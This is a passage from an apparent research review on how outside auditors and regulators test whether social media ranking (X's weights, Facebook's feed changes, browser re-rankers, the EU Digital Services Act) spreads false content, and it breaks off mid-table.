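The best set of weights achieved 74.6% of the gate's reduction, but it ranked posts on predicted quotes alone, and no platform is likely to want that feed. When the new order had to stay very close to X's, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95, the best set achieved 24.3% of the gate's reduction. When the correlation had to be at least 0.90, the best set achieved 64.0%.

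Li and Gao conclude that changing the weights does not help, but their figures support only the weaker claim that most changes don't help. A well-chosen change can have more than half the gate's effect while roughly preserving X's order. An auditor who found a gap like this one shouldn't assume that the weights are irrelevant.

A further test used X's August 2026 weights, including the lower weight on replies. The credibility gap showed no statistically significant change, and the order of posts barely moved. But the simulator predicts only four actions, so the test leaves out X's new weight for copied links and its negative weights for blocks and reports. Either could affect low-credibility posts more than the change to replies did.

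### How much the gate achieved

With a threshold of 2, the gate cut low-credibility posts' share of all views by 8.1% and raised the high-credibility share by 6.4%. Since the two shares add up to 100%, the low-credibility share must have fallen from roughly 44% to just over 40%. With a threshold of 1, the gate cut the low-credibility share by 5.0%. Li and Gao also estimate that the gate would increase engagement per view, so they expect a platform to lose nothing by adopting it.

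Some of this effect probably comes from how the simulator allocates views. It gives each post views in proportion to its score, whereas a real feed uses scores only to order posts. If two posts score 4 and 2, the simulator gives the first twice as many views. Squaring every score would give it four times as many, but wouldn't change a real feed because the order would stay the same. Squaring the weighted sum also keeps every exchange rate fixed, so the theorem covers this change, although the search through 2,083 sets of weights doesn't include it.

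The gate stretches the scores in a similar way, since it shrinks middling scores much more than high ones. The top 10% of posts were the same with the gate as without it, and at least 98% of the top 20% were too. Li and Gao offer this as reassurance that engagement would not suffer. But if people mostly see the top of a feed, it is also a reason to expect little change in how much low-credibility content they see. (Real feeds choose from different posts for each user, so the overlap within one person's feed could be smaller.)

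A placebo test supports the same conclusion. Li and Gao built a second gate that held back posts with few predicted likes and reposts instead of replies and quotes. If the original gate reduced low-credibility posts only because they drew too few replies, the second gate should have had little effect on them. It still achieved about two-thirds of the original reduction. High-credibility posts tend to have higher predicted engagement of most kinds, so almost any rule that favours high scores more strongly will favour them.

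The remaining third seems to depend on replies and quotes. The placebo moved posts that relied on likes and reposts up the ranking, while the real gate moved them down. The real gate also moved down 52.8% of low-credibility posts and 38.6% of high-credibility ones. These percentages do not depend on how the simulator allocates views. So the gate reordered posts in the intended direction, mostly in the middle of the ranking, but the headline figure of 8% probably overstates what users would notice.

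### Misleading posts get through the gate

Li and Gao tested how the gate treats misleading claims, which an auditor looking for false content needs to know. They had a language model rate the claims in 400 labelled posts without seeing how credible the sources were. The gate failed this test, because it demoted the posts rated misleading slightly less than the others.

Li and Gao repeated the check with 851 posts that had Community Notes, 805 of which the note writers had rated misleading. These posts relied less on likes and reposts than similar posts without notes, so the gate would again have held them back slightly less. They conclude that predictions of engagement carry little information about whether a claim is true, and do not present their gate as a misinformation detector.

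This is unusually direct evidence that the choice of label can change an auditor's verdict. An auditor who counted links to unreliable sites would have credited the gate with an improvement, while one who checked claims would have found no improvement or a slight worsening.

As a possible remedy, Li and Gao trained a text classifier on the 400 rated posts and used it to lower the scores of posts that looked misleading. At full strength, the classifier undid the gate's effect on posts that relied on fast reactions, because the posts it flagged tended to rely less on those reactions. At a much lower strength, both effects remained. They call this a proof of concept and estimate that a proper test would need a few thousand rated posts. The combined rule would also put an opaque model back into the weighting layer, because an auditor could see the classifier's strength but not its reasons for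 flagging a post.

### Do replies show thought?

The case for the gate rests partly on the idea that people stop to think before they reply. Li and Gao take this idea from dual-process theory in psychology, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, effortful thinking. In their data, longer posts and posts by authors with more followers drew a larger share of replies. Posts with low-credibility links or many capital letters drew a larger share of reposts.

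These patterns have other explanations. People may reply to a well-known author because they hope to be noticed. When Li and Gao gave the ranker only three inputs (follower count, post length and whether the post contained a link), a simpler version of the gate still favoured high-credibility posts. It may have done so largely by favouring long posts from big accounts. Angry or disgusted language, which ought to separate impulsive reactions from thoughtful ones, made almost no difference to the mix of posts.

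People also reply to tell an author that a post is false. On X, disputing comments accumulate under many misleading posts before a Community Note appears, which may be why the posts with notes passed the gate so easily. A feed that treats those replies as a sign of quality would promote a post because people were objecting to it.

Facebook's 2018 change is another reason for caution, because it rewarded comments and political parties said it pushed them towards negative posts. But it also rewarded reshares, so we can't tell from it how much of the harm came from comments.

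Li and Gao repeated their simulation with other ways of dividing the actions into fast and slow, and the gap narrowed every time. This makes the numerical result more robust but the psychological explanation less convincing, since the result does not seem to depend on replies being the thoughtful reaction. They expect the gate to be hard to manipulate because replies take more effort than likes, but software can now write replies with little effort, and an outrageous lie may attract many real ones.

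### When people with extreme views share the most

*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) models a feedback loop in which people's likes and shares change the ranking, and the ranking changes what the next people read. The simulation of X leaves out what happens after users react.

The model concerns a question with a true answer on a scale, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. People's opinions and the positions of news items are each scattered around the truth in a bell curve. People can see which side an item is on before they open it, and most prefer their own side. They are also more likely to click on items near the top of the list.

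After reading an item, a person may "highlight" it, which stands for a like or a share. People do this only if the item is close to their own opinion, and those with extreme opinions do it more often. In the simplest version, the chance that a person is the kind who highlights is

*1 − e^(−z²/2)*

where *z* is how far the person's opinion lies from the middle, in standard deviations. The chance is zero in the middle, 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two.

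The platform ranks items by popularity. A click adds 1 and a highlight adds a further *η*, so the average reader who clicks on an item adds

*1 + η × (chance that the reader highlights it)*

For example, suppose 5% of readers highlight a moderate item and 25% highlight an extreme one. If *η* is 0, each reader adds 1 to either item. If *η* is 10, each reader adds 1.5 to the moderate item and 3.5 to the extreme one. The extreme item rises, more people click on it, and some of them highlight it.

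Germano and colleagues prove that raising *η* increases engagement, polarisation and misinformation, provided that the news items are no more spread out than people's opinions. The proof also assumes that an item's average rank improves linearly with its expected popularity, an approximation their simulations support. In one simulation, raising *η* from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between what people read and the truth from 2.4 to 3.6. Misinformation increases even though nobody in the model wants to mislead anyone, because a minority of active users has more influence on the ranking than everyone else.

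That result depends heavily on who shares. When Germano and colleagues made everyone equally likely to highlight an item, the same increase in *η* reduced the average distance from 2.4 to 1.7. More people are near the truth than far from it, so their combined highlights pushed accurate items up. An auditor who found a high weight on shares could not tell from the weight alone which case applied.

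There is some evidence for the more worrying case in politics. Germano and colleagues cite data on more than 10 million American Facebook users, in which shared political news clustered at the two ideological extremes but shared sport and entertainment news did not. They infer that rewarding shares may be harmless, or even helpful, outside politics.

Their definition of misinformation matches false content less closely than a source rating does. They define it as distance from the truth on a single scale and assume that opinions and news items both cluster around the truth, which makes moderate items accurate by assumption. But a moderate article can contain an invented statistic, and an unpopular position can be correct. They also consider a case where the truth lies far from the dividing line between the two sides. People with accurate opinions then count as extreme and highlight more,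 so rewarding highlights can reduce misinformation.

### The price of engagement

In the main version of the model, engagement is highest when the weight is as high as possible, but misinformation and polarisation are lowest when it is zero. Germano and colleagues propose a tax on each highlight to bring the platform's interests closer to the public's. Regulators could count likes and shares without having to decide which posts are true.

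They say a higher tax leads the platform to choose a lower weight. In their model, however, each person clicks on exactly one item, so the total number of clicks never changes. The platform gains one unit of engagement from each highlight and pays the tax on it. It therefore chooses the highest possible weight if the tax is less than one unit, and zero weight if the tax is more. A real tax might work more gradually, for instance if the ranking also affected how long people stayed on the app, which the model does not include.

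The researchers compared their predictions with surveys from around the time of Facebook's 2018 change. In Italy, people who used the internet to form political opinions became about 5 percentage points more likely to place themselves outside the moderate centre, relative to people who did not. In the United States, Facebook users became 4 to 7 points more likely to call themselves very liberal or very conservative, relative to users of other social media.

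This is evidence about polarisation, and neither survey measured whether people saw or believed false posts. The Italian survey did not ask about Facebook itself. Facebook's change also rewarded comments, which the model doesn't include. A highlight in the model is always an endorsement, but people often comment because they disagree.

### Smaller artificial networks

Other researchers have simulated how false content spreads among software agents that follow one another. In *Agent-Based Exploration of Recommendation Systems in Misinformation Propagation*, Jakobsen, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025) created 200 agents, including bots and influencers, and an initial pool of 400 news items, 10% of them false. They compared five recommenders and counted an agent as infected after it engaged with a false item.

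| Recommender | Average share of agents infected | False items recommended per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Items on topics the agent likes | 26.3% | 11.1 |
| Items similar to those the agent chose before | 26.7% | 10.6 |
| Items that similar agents chose | 39.8% | 12.0 |
| Random | 40.5% | 12.0 |
| Popular items | 47.6% | 13.6 |

The random recommender is a useful baseline because it favours no item. Ranking by popularity spread more false content than this baseline, and matching items to an agent's interests spread less. The differences in infection were much larger than the differences in what the recommenders showed, perhaps because agents passed items on to their followers.

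Jakobsen and colleagues gave every false item 1.5 times the initial engagement of a true one, so a recommender that promotes popular items was likely to promote false ones. They also chose the numbers of bots, followers and false items by their own judgement, because they found too little published research to base them on. The experiment shows what ranking by popularity does if false items are more engaging, but it doesn't test whether they are.

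A simulation's result can depend on a setting with no obvious connection to the ranking rule. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes a simulation in which language models play the users. When each agent could take at most 12 actions per step, a recommender modelled on Twitter's appeared to produce no more activity than a chronological feed. When the limit was raised to 20, the recommender produced 16.9 actions per active agent, compared with 15.6 for the chronological feed. Varying such limits would help researchers avoid wrongly concluding that ranking has no effect.

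Many simulations with language models study opinions instead of false content, judging by the overview in *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026). *CoSimRec* (2026) is closer to an auditor's problem because it simulates coordinated accounts that try to push their content into other users' recommendations. One of its rankers is a readable sum of terms for popularity, freshness, the match with a user's interests, the behaviour of similar users, quality and risk. A researcher can remove the popularity term from a formula like this and see whether the coordinated accounts lose their advantage.

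### Testing the weights without opening the model

With a platform's stored predictions, its weights and a set of labelled posts, an auditor could run the most useful of these tests on a real feed without a simulator. As in a ranking GAM, the average difference in score between false and true posts is a sum, here with one term for each weight:

*w₁ × (difference in predicted replies) + w₂ × (difference in predicted reposts) + …*

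Each term shows how much one weight helps or hurts the false posts. In Li and Gao's averages, the predicted chance of a reply was 4.4 percentage points lower for low-credibility posts than for high-credibility posts, and the predicted chance of a repost was 2 points higher. With their other weights unchanged, the average low-credibility post would have outscored the average high-credibility post only if X had cut the reply weight from 13.5 to below about 0.1. An auditor could calculate this without knowing why the model made any of its predictions.

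The auditor could also re-sort the posts under thousands of other sets of weights, and under rules that no set of weights can reproduce, such as the gate. A placebo rule would help separate the effect of a particular reaction from the effect of favouring popular posts in general. All of these tests should use labels for claims as well as sources, and the order of posts in each user's feed, since the platform controls that order.

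On X, an auditor would need more than the weights. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the live code in X's 2025 release depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had withheld. X has since released more, but an auditor who had to guess at a missing filter could blame the weights for the filter's effects. Stored predictions would also reflect any bias in the model that made them. If the model overestimated how often people repost false claims, the calculation would show that the repost weight favoured those claims, but the error would be in the predictions. The auditor would have to compare the predictions with what users did to detect this.

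Li and Gao suggest a field test to learn how people respond to a new rule. With a platform's cooperation, real users would see the reordered feed and could reply to, repost or ignore the posts in it.

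## Outside audits and field experiments on live feeds

Some researchers have tested live feeds, a few with a platform's help and most without it. They study the ranker's output without examining its internal workings. An auditor would want to learn from such tests why a user saw a particular post, whether the feed favours false posts, what a different ranking rule would do, or whether the live system works as the platform describes. No design answers all four questions, and the results on false content are mixed.

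### Comparing view counts

The easiest audits to run use public numbers. In a study published in 2024, Giulio Corsi collected about 2.7 million Twitter posts on COVID-19 and climate change from two weeks in January 2023. He compared posts that linked to low-credibility sites with other posts that had similar engagement and came from accounts with similar numbers of followers. The posts linking to low-credibility sites got more views overall, and most of the difference came from high-engagement posts by accounts with many followers.

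In Li and Gao's election data, low-credibility posts averaged about a third as many impressions as high-credibility ones. Both findings can be true because Li and Gao's averages don't adjust for engagement or follower counts.

But adjusting for engagement creates another problem, because engagement itself depends on views. Suppose two posts each have 100 likes, the first from 5,000 views and the second from 10,000. The second post looks amplified, but it may have appealed to a smaller share of its viewers, 1% rather than 2%. To separate the two explanations, an auditor would need a log of where each view came from and what the ranker predicted before anyone had reacted.

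### Test accounts

An auditor can set up automated test accounts, choose whom each one follows and what it clicks, and record its feed. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier audits of this kind on Twitter. One, with eight accounts, found that the ranking favoured recent and popular posts. Another found that the ranking showed fewer links to outside websites but slightly favoured low-quality news sources. In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 accounts on X during the 2024 American election campaign. About half of the posts in the test accounts' For You feeds came from accounts they did not follow, and new accounts' feeds leaned to the right.

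Test accounts are a good way to check a platform's description of its ranker. For example, X's published code cuts a post's score by a quarter if the user does not follow the author. An auditor could give two accounts the same history, have only one of them follow a certain author, and see whether that author's posts appear lower in the other account's feed. If they never did, the auditor would have reason to doubt the description. If they did, the auditor could calculate the discount from the stored scores but not from the size of the drop, because a post's position also depends on the posts it competes with and following an author switches off some of X's filters.

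Test accounts are less useful for measuring how much false content people see. A ranker that learns from each user's history may show most false posts to people who have shared such posts for years, and a two-week-old account has no such history.

### Real users' browsers

Wang and colleagues recruited American X users in late 2023 and had them install a browser extension that recorded every post they saw. The extension changed nothing in the first week. In the second week it set each person's home page to either the For You feed or the chronological Following feed, chosen at random, and in the third week it switched each person to the other feed. The analysis covers 243 people and 846,494 posts. Each person serves as their own comparison, so differences in taste between users can't explain the results.

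The researchers rated news links with scores from Ad Fontes Media, a company that grades outlets for reliability and political slant. They expected the ranked feed to show less reliable news. The difference in reliability was not statistically significant, although their abstract describes the ranked feed's news as "slightly more reliable". The sources in the ranked feed were less politically extreme and less often matched the user's own politics.

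The ranked feed did show much less news. Links to rated news sites appeared in 0.94% of posts during the ranked week and 3.26% during the chronological week, so an audit's result can depend heavily on the denominator. Suppose 5% of the news links in both feeds lead to low-credibility sites. An auditor who counts those links per news link would correctly find no difference, while one who counts them per 1,000 posts would find about 0.5 in the ranked feed and 1.6 in the chronological one, and could correctly report that ranking cuts exposure by 71%.

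Wang and colleagues could rate only about nine of every 1,000 posts a person saw in the ranked week. With so few rated links per person, they could easily have missed a moderate difference in reliability.

This design can compare two feeds that a platform already offers, but it can't show why they differ. X may have ranked posts with links lower because of a rule about links or because its model predicted fewer replies to them. An auditor with the stored predictions and the weights could work out which.

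### Dating a change from outside

Other researchers look for signs of ranking changes in years of public data. McNally and Bastos (2025), in *The News Feed is not a Black Box*, collected about a million Guardian articles from 2011 to 2020, along with the likes, comments and shares they received on Facebook. They used company announcements, industry research and leaks to list 52 changes to Facebook's ranking. They then tested whether adding the dates of past changes to data on past engagement improved predictions of engagement.

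It did for hard news, with a delay of 19 days, but not for opinion, lifestyle, sport or arts. McNally and Bastos think the delay fits the way companies release software in stages. The evidence is fairly weak, however, because the hard news result has a p-value of 0.033, and with five separate tests there is a 23% chance that at least one would fall below 0.05 by luck. Outside events also show up in the data, such as the cluster of unusual engagement with sport in July 2014, during the football World Cup.

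*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) compared 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations with about 396,000 posts by 21 other pages, such as sports leagues and restaurant chains, from January 2016 to February 2025. Between 2021 and 2024, when Meta was deliberately showing less news, reactions per news post fell by about 78%, although news organisations posted as much as before. Reactions to the other pages rose by 78%.

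To estimate the effect of a change, they divide one ratio by another:

*effect = (news reactions after ÷ before) ÷ (other reactions after ÷ before)*

The totals for the whole period give a ratio of 0.22 ÷ 1.78, or 0.12, an apparent fall of 88%. Posts compete for places in a feed, so if Facebook gave the places it took from news to sports and shops, the comparison group gained from the same change and the ratio exaggerates the loss.

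The dates are uncertain too. Talaga and colleagues used a statistical method to find when reactions changed, then looked for events near those dates. The method put one of the two significant drops at 11 April 2022, six weeks before the announcement they connect it with. Meta may have started the change early, or something else may have caused the drop. They found 399 policy announcements in nine years, roughly one every eight days, so nearly any date falls close to one. A log of what Meta changed and when would remove most of this guesswork.

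The results by outlet quality are the most relevant to false content. Over the whole period, low-quality outlets received an average of 2,924 reactions per post and high-quality outlets 915. While Meta was limiting news, the gap almost disappeared because low-quality outlets lost the most. So a rule that limited news in general, without scoring its truth, probably reduced the reach of both unreliable and reliable news. After Meta ended the policy in January 2025, reactions recovered only for low- and medium-quality outlets. The data stop five weeks after that announcement and include the start of Donald Trump's second term, so it is too early to attribute the uneven recovery to the new ranking.

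Reactions are also an indirect measure of views, though Talaga and colleagues checked that the two are related. In *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, Shaw combines Facebook's 2018 update with a model of why people reshare news, and concludes that design choices that strengthen echo chambers amplify misinformation. This result depends on his assumption that people share articles partly to protect their reputations and partly to spread facts.

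### Switching Facebook's ranking off

An experiment can avoid most of these problems by giving different feeds to similar people at the same time. The best-known one took place during the 2020 American election, when Meta let outside academics change the feeds of consenting users. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), a random group got a chronological feed for three months while the others kept the ranked feed. More than 23,000 people took part on Facebook and more than 21,000 on Instagram.

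Facebook's chronological feed had a share of content from untrustworthy sources more than two-thirds higher than the ranked feed's, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*. These sources supplied about 2.6% of the ranked feed, which implies about 4.4% of the chronological one. Ranking therefore reduced their share by 41% relative to the chronological feed, contrary to what one would expect if engagement ranking were to blame for false news.

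One likely reason is that a chronological feed favours anyone who posts often. Another is that it removes all of the ranking at once, including Facebook's demotions of suspect posts. The experiment would have given the same result even if the weights on comments and reshares favoured untrustworthy sources, as long as the demotions more than offset them. An auditor with the stored scores could have calculated the two effects separately.

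The chronological feed also made people spend much less time on the platform, which affected how many untrustworthy posts they saw. If they looked at a fifth fewer posts, for instance, that number would have risen by about 35% instead of 69%.

A companion experiment came closer to testing one part of the ranking. For three months, about 23,000 Facebook users had feeds without reshared posts (Princeton SPIA, 2023). This cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary by New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP). But it cut political news by more than half, a larger share than for untrustworthy content, and participants knew less about current events as a result.

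The result fits what Facebook's own researchers had found about reshares. An auditor can learn from it what would happen under one specific alternative, but not the effect of a smaller change, such as halving the weight on reshares. It also leaves out most of the effect on cascades, because everyone outside the experiment kept resharing.

### The emergency measures

The experiment by Guess and colleagues ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, and the ranked feed it used as a comparison changed partway through. Around the election of 3 November, Meta introduced 63 emergency changes, known inside the company as "break-glass" measures, to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes.

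Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect from a separate Meta dataset, which counts views of links to more than a thousand news sites. From election day until early March 2021, the share of views going to untrustworthy sites fell by about 24%. They concluded that the emergency measures might explain a considerable part of the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds. Readers could have concluded that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation, although the results partly reflected a temporary ranking.

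For a rough estimate, suppose the emergency measures cut the untrustworthy share of the ranked feed by 24% from election day onwards, which covers 51 of the experiment's 91 days. Without them, the average share over the whole experiment would have been about 3.0% instead of 2.6%. If the measures had applied from the first day, the average without them would have been about 3.4%. On these assumptions, the measures account for between a fifth and a half of the gap between the two feeds, and the ordinary ranking would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, where the share was 4.4%.

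The calculation mixes two kinds of measurement, because Bagchi and colleagues counted links to badly rated news sites while Guess and colleagues counted all content from sources that fact-checkers had flagged. The emergency measures may also have reduced such content in the chronological feed, since its users saw what everyone else had shared. A change in the news, rather than in the ranking, could have caused some of the 24% fall.

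Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. This caveat is fair, but readers could not learn from it that the system had changed during the study. Bagchi and colleagues note that the researchers had registered their plans in advance, while platforms do not register changes to their algorithms. A company could even improve its ranking while knowing that someone is studying it, though Bagchi and colleagues do not claim that Meta did so.

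This dispute is the best argument for a change log in the research on live feeds. The public still does not know when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did. With the dates, Guess and colleagues could have compared the feeds before and after each change, and the emergency measures would have made the experiment more informative. A readable model without dates would not have helped, because an auditor might have read the September version and applied it to the November results.

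### Switching X's ranking on

Researchers can run experiments on X without the company's permission because users can choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. In total, 4,965 people completed the study.

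About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed before the experiment began. When the researchers moved some of these people to the ranked feed, their opinions on policy and current events shifted towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Moving people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

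The estimated effect of switching the ranking on is based on 1,206 people, so it is less precise than the size of the whole study suggests. The comparison for switching it off included 3,759 people, so a small sample does not explain why it found no effect. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the ranked feed led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking was switched off.

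They studied political attitudes, not false content, but this explanation matters for any audit that uses a chronological feed as a baseline. Suppose the ranked feed once recommended an account that invents stories, and a user followed it. On the chronological feed, she now sees everything that account posts. An auditor comparing the two feeds might conclude that ranking protects her from false stories, although she found the account only because of the ranking. This may have affected the results of Guess and colleagues, whose participants had used Facebook's ranked feed before the experiment.

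Gauthier and colleagues also used a browser extension to save the first 100 posts that some participants saw in each feed. The ranking promoted conservative content and demoted posts by traditional media. Wang and colleagues also found less news in the ranked feed a few months later. Neither result shows that the posts replacing the news were false.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's feed in February 2023 and published the results in a journal in 2025. They collected ten posts from the ranked feed and ten from the chronological feed of each of 806 users, who then rated the posts. Among political posts, 62% of those in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. The ranked feed also contained more hostility towards the other political side. This is good evidence that the ranking favoured divisive posts, but only indirect evidence about false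 ones, because anger does not reliably indicate that a post is false.

### When the audit and the ranker share a label

Most of these studies count something other than false claims, and that choice can decide the result. Guess and colleagues relied on fact-checkers who worked with Meta, and classed a source as untrustworthy once it had at least two strikes for misinformation. But Facebook used the same fact-checks to decide which posts and sources to demote, so part of their result is that Facebook showed less of what it had already flagged.

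Posts that nobody flagged could reverse the conclusion. Say that misleading but unflagged posts made up 10% of the ranked feed and 8% of the chronological feed. Adding the content from flagged sources gives 12.6% and 12.4%. The ranked feed would then be 41% better on the official label and slightly worse on all misleading content. (The 10% and 8% are invented, as no one has measured them.)

In 2024 Allen, Watts and Rand combined Facebook's data on views with experiments on how vaccine stories changed people's intentions to get vaccinated. They estimated that unflagged misleading content about vaccines had 46 times the total impact of content flagged by fact-checkers. A flagged story was more likely to put a reader off vaccination than an unflagged one, but few people saw flagged stories. Many more saw accurate reports of rare deaths after vaccination, which left a misleading impression of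 the risk.

A fact-checker could not have marked most of those stories false, so this auditor's test does not cover them. But a feed might cause more harm with true stories than with false ones, and an audit that counts only false claims would miss that harm.

*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest measurement of how common flagged sources were, covering all active American adults on both platforms. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), gives the figures in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, but 23% of users received nearly 80% of all content from these sources. For the most exposed 2.5%, such content made up about 60%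 of the political and social posts they saw from pages and groups.

An audit that reports only an average can miss the people most affected. A random sample of 243 users, the number Wang and colleagues had, would include about six people from a group that makes up 2.5% of users. If a ranker showed those six more false posts and everyone else fewer, the average might not change.

Rizoiu's main criticism is that the "untrustworthy" label covers only content that Meta's fact-checking system detected, so anything it missed counted as trustworthy. Meta's partners published only about 300 American fact-checks in January 2020, and software matched their verdicts to other posts, labelling about 180 million items over the year.

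Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues also ran an experiment during the election. They removed most posts by untrustworthy sources from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers, which cut exposure by about 70%. This had no measurable effect on any of the beliefs and attitudes they tested, even among people who had seen a lot of such content before. Rizoiu notes that the change removed only about three of the 250 posts a typical participant saw each day, on a platform the emergency measures had already cleaned up. The experiment shows that a platform can greatly reduce exposure, but not whether the ranking had increased it in the first place.

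Checking individual claims avoids some of these problems. David Lazer and colleagues studied the spread on Facebook, from summer 2020 to 1 February 2021, of posts that fact-checkers had rated false. According to Northeastern Global News, they mapped the path of every post that anyone had shared at least once. Most content spread through one large burst from a page or group, followed by short chains of reshares. With a record like this, an auditor could measure a cascade directly instead of guessing its size from averages. But fact-checkers often choose claims that are already spreading, so the false posts in the data are not a random sample.

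Source ratings are a poor substitute for checking articles. A related study, whose abstract appears in the National Science Foundation's record of *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, labelled individual news articles by journalistic standards. Labels for whole sources matched the articles' political leanings reasonably well, but for credibility they were "almost the same as flipping a coin". If that holds for the links in a feed, random errors in the labels would tend to hide a real difference between two feeds. This is another reason not to read much into the similar reliability scores that Wang and colleagues found.

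Future audits may have even fewer labels. Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in April 2025, so nobody can repeat the 2020 experiments there with the same definition of an untrustworthy source.

### Why the results disagree

The main measurements of unreliable content differ in almost every choice an auditor has to make:

| Audit | Platform and time | Compared with | What counted | Result |
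|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corsi | Twitter, January 2023 | Posts with similar engagement and followers | Links to low-credibility sites | More views |
| Wang and colleagues | X, late 2023 | The same users' chronological feeds | Reliability of each rated news link | No significant difference |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook, late 2020 | Other users' chronological feeds | All content from flagged sources | 41% smaller share in the ranked feed |
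| Bagchi and colleagues | Facebook, 2020 to 2021 | The ranked feed without emergency measures | Views of links to badly rated sites | 24% smaller share with the measures |

Differences between the platforms probably explain some of the disagreement. Facebook had a large fact-checking programme in 2020 and used it in ranking. Twitter had no equivalent when Corsi collected his data, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company and dismissed much of its staff. Facebook's ranker may well have held unreliable sources back when Twitter's did not.

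But the difference in baselines alone could produce opposite results. Corsi compared only posts that had attracted engagement, while a chronological feed also includes posts that nobody liked. If low-credibility sources post often but most of their posts get little engagement, a chronological feed will contain many of those posts. Ranking will then seem to suppress these sources, even if their few successful posts spread unusually far. An auditor with a sample of complete feeds could quickly test this by applying both comparisons to the same posts.

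None of these baselines shows what people would post if no feed were ranked. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking teaches people which posts spread and so gradually changes the posts available to everyone. He thinks this helps explain the mixed findings of short experiments, because a few thousand people who switch to a chronological feed for three months still see posts by authors who write for the ranked one. His article is a commentary and doesn't measure this effect, but the political parties' response to Facebook's 2018 change somewhat supports his argument.

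To observe this effect, a platform would have to change the ranking for a whole community and wait for its authors to adapt. Otherwise, an auditor has to rely on past ranking changes, which requires knowing when they happened. If Meta published when and in which countries it changed each weight, researchers could compare posts from places that got the change early with posts from places that got it later.

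### Re-ranking in the browser

Researchers can test a new ranking rule without waiting for a platform to adopt it. They can use a browser extension that reorders the platform's posts before the user sees them. In an experiment cited by Gauthier and colleagues, Piccardi and colleagues used this method on X for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. They moved posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes and partisan animosity up or down in the feeds of about 1,250 volunteers. Showing people fewer such posts made them feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and showing them more had the opposite effect.

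This shows that a re-ordered feed can affect real people within days. The same kind of experiment could test Li and Gao's gate, or any other readable rule, and measure whether users shared fewer false posts. It would reveal nothing about the weights X uses, because the extension replaces the final order without access to how X produced it.

In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's popular feed with the same posts in different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that someone would choose to read it by about 40%, but did not significantly change how misleading people thought it was. A re-ranker that moves a false post down a few places should therefore reduce the number of people who open it, but not make those who do more sceptical.

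Bayiz and colleagues designed their credibility re-ranker to work in a browser as well. Their simpler method, which adds credibility to each post's score, needs scores that only the platform has. The browser version needs only the order of the posts. It looks for a new order that minimises

*α × (total number of places moved) − (expected credibility of what the user sees)*

They assume that the user reads from the top and continues past each post with a fixed probability. Suppose that probability is 0.8. Their formula lets a user leave before the first post, so the chance of seeing the first post is 0.80 and the second 0.64. If the top three posts have credibilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8, swapping the first two adds (0.80 − 0.64) × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.112 to the expected credibility. The swap moves two posts by one place each, so the penalty is 2*α*. The method makes the swap when *α* is 0.05 but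 keeps the original order when *α* is 0.06.

No one has yet tested the method on a live feed. Bayiz and colleagues built sample feeds of 50 posts sorted by likes, then re-ranked them. The re-ranked feeds came within 7% of the best possible trade-off between likes and credibility, and within 4% for users who read only about five posts. But every post in these feeds had at least one Community Note, so disputed posts were far more common than in an ordinary feed.

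That difference could matter a lot. The language model scored 79% on F1, a measure that combines the share of false claims it flags with the share of its flags that are correct. About half of the claims in that test were false. If both shares were 79%, the model wrongly flagged about 22% of the true claims. In a feed where 2% of posts are false, the same error rates would mean that about 14 of every 15 posts it marked down were true. Later human ratings could correct some of these mistakes, but most posts never get any.

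A re-ranker in the browser is also limited to the posts the platform sends. It can move a false post from second place to fortieth, but it can't restore an accurate post that X removed from the pool before the feed reached the user. Testing a rule for the whole ranker would require the full list of several hundred candidate posts, which only the platform has.

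## What regulators can require platforms to show

EU law can make a platform hand over records that no browser extension receives, such as the predictions used to rank each post. The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on services that reach at least 45 million people a month, about a tenth of the EU's population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services qualify and enforces the rules against them (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X all qualify.

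Five of the Act's duties do roughly the work that refusal letters, validation and examination do in lending:

| Duty | Who receives the information | What it contains | Nearest equivalent in lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main ranking parameters (Article 27) | Every user | A general description of the most important criteria | None, since lenders need not publish their scorecards |
| Reasons for restricting a post (Article 17) | The person who posted it | The facts and the rule behind the decision | The letter to a refused applicant |
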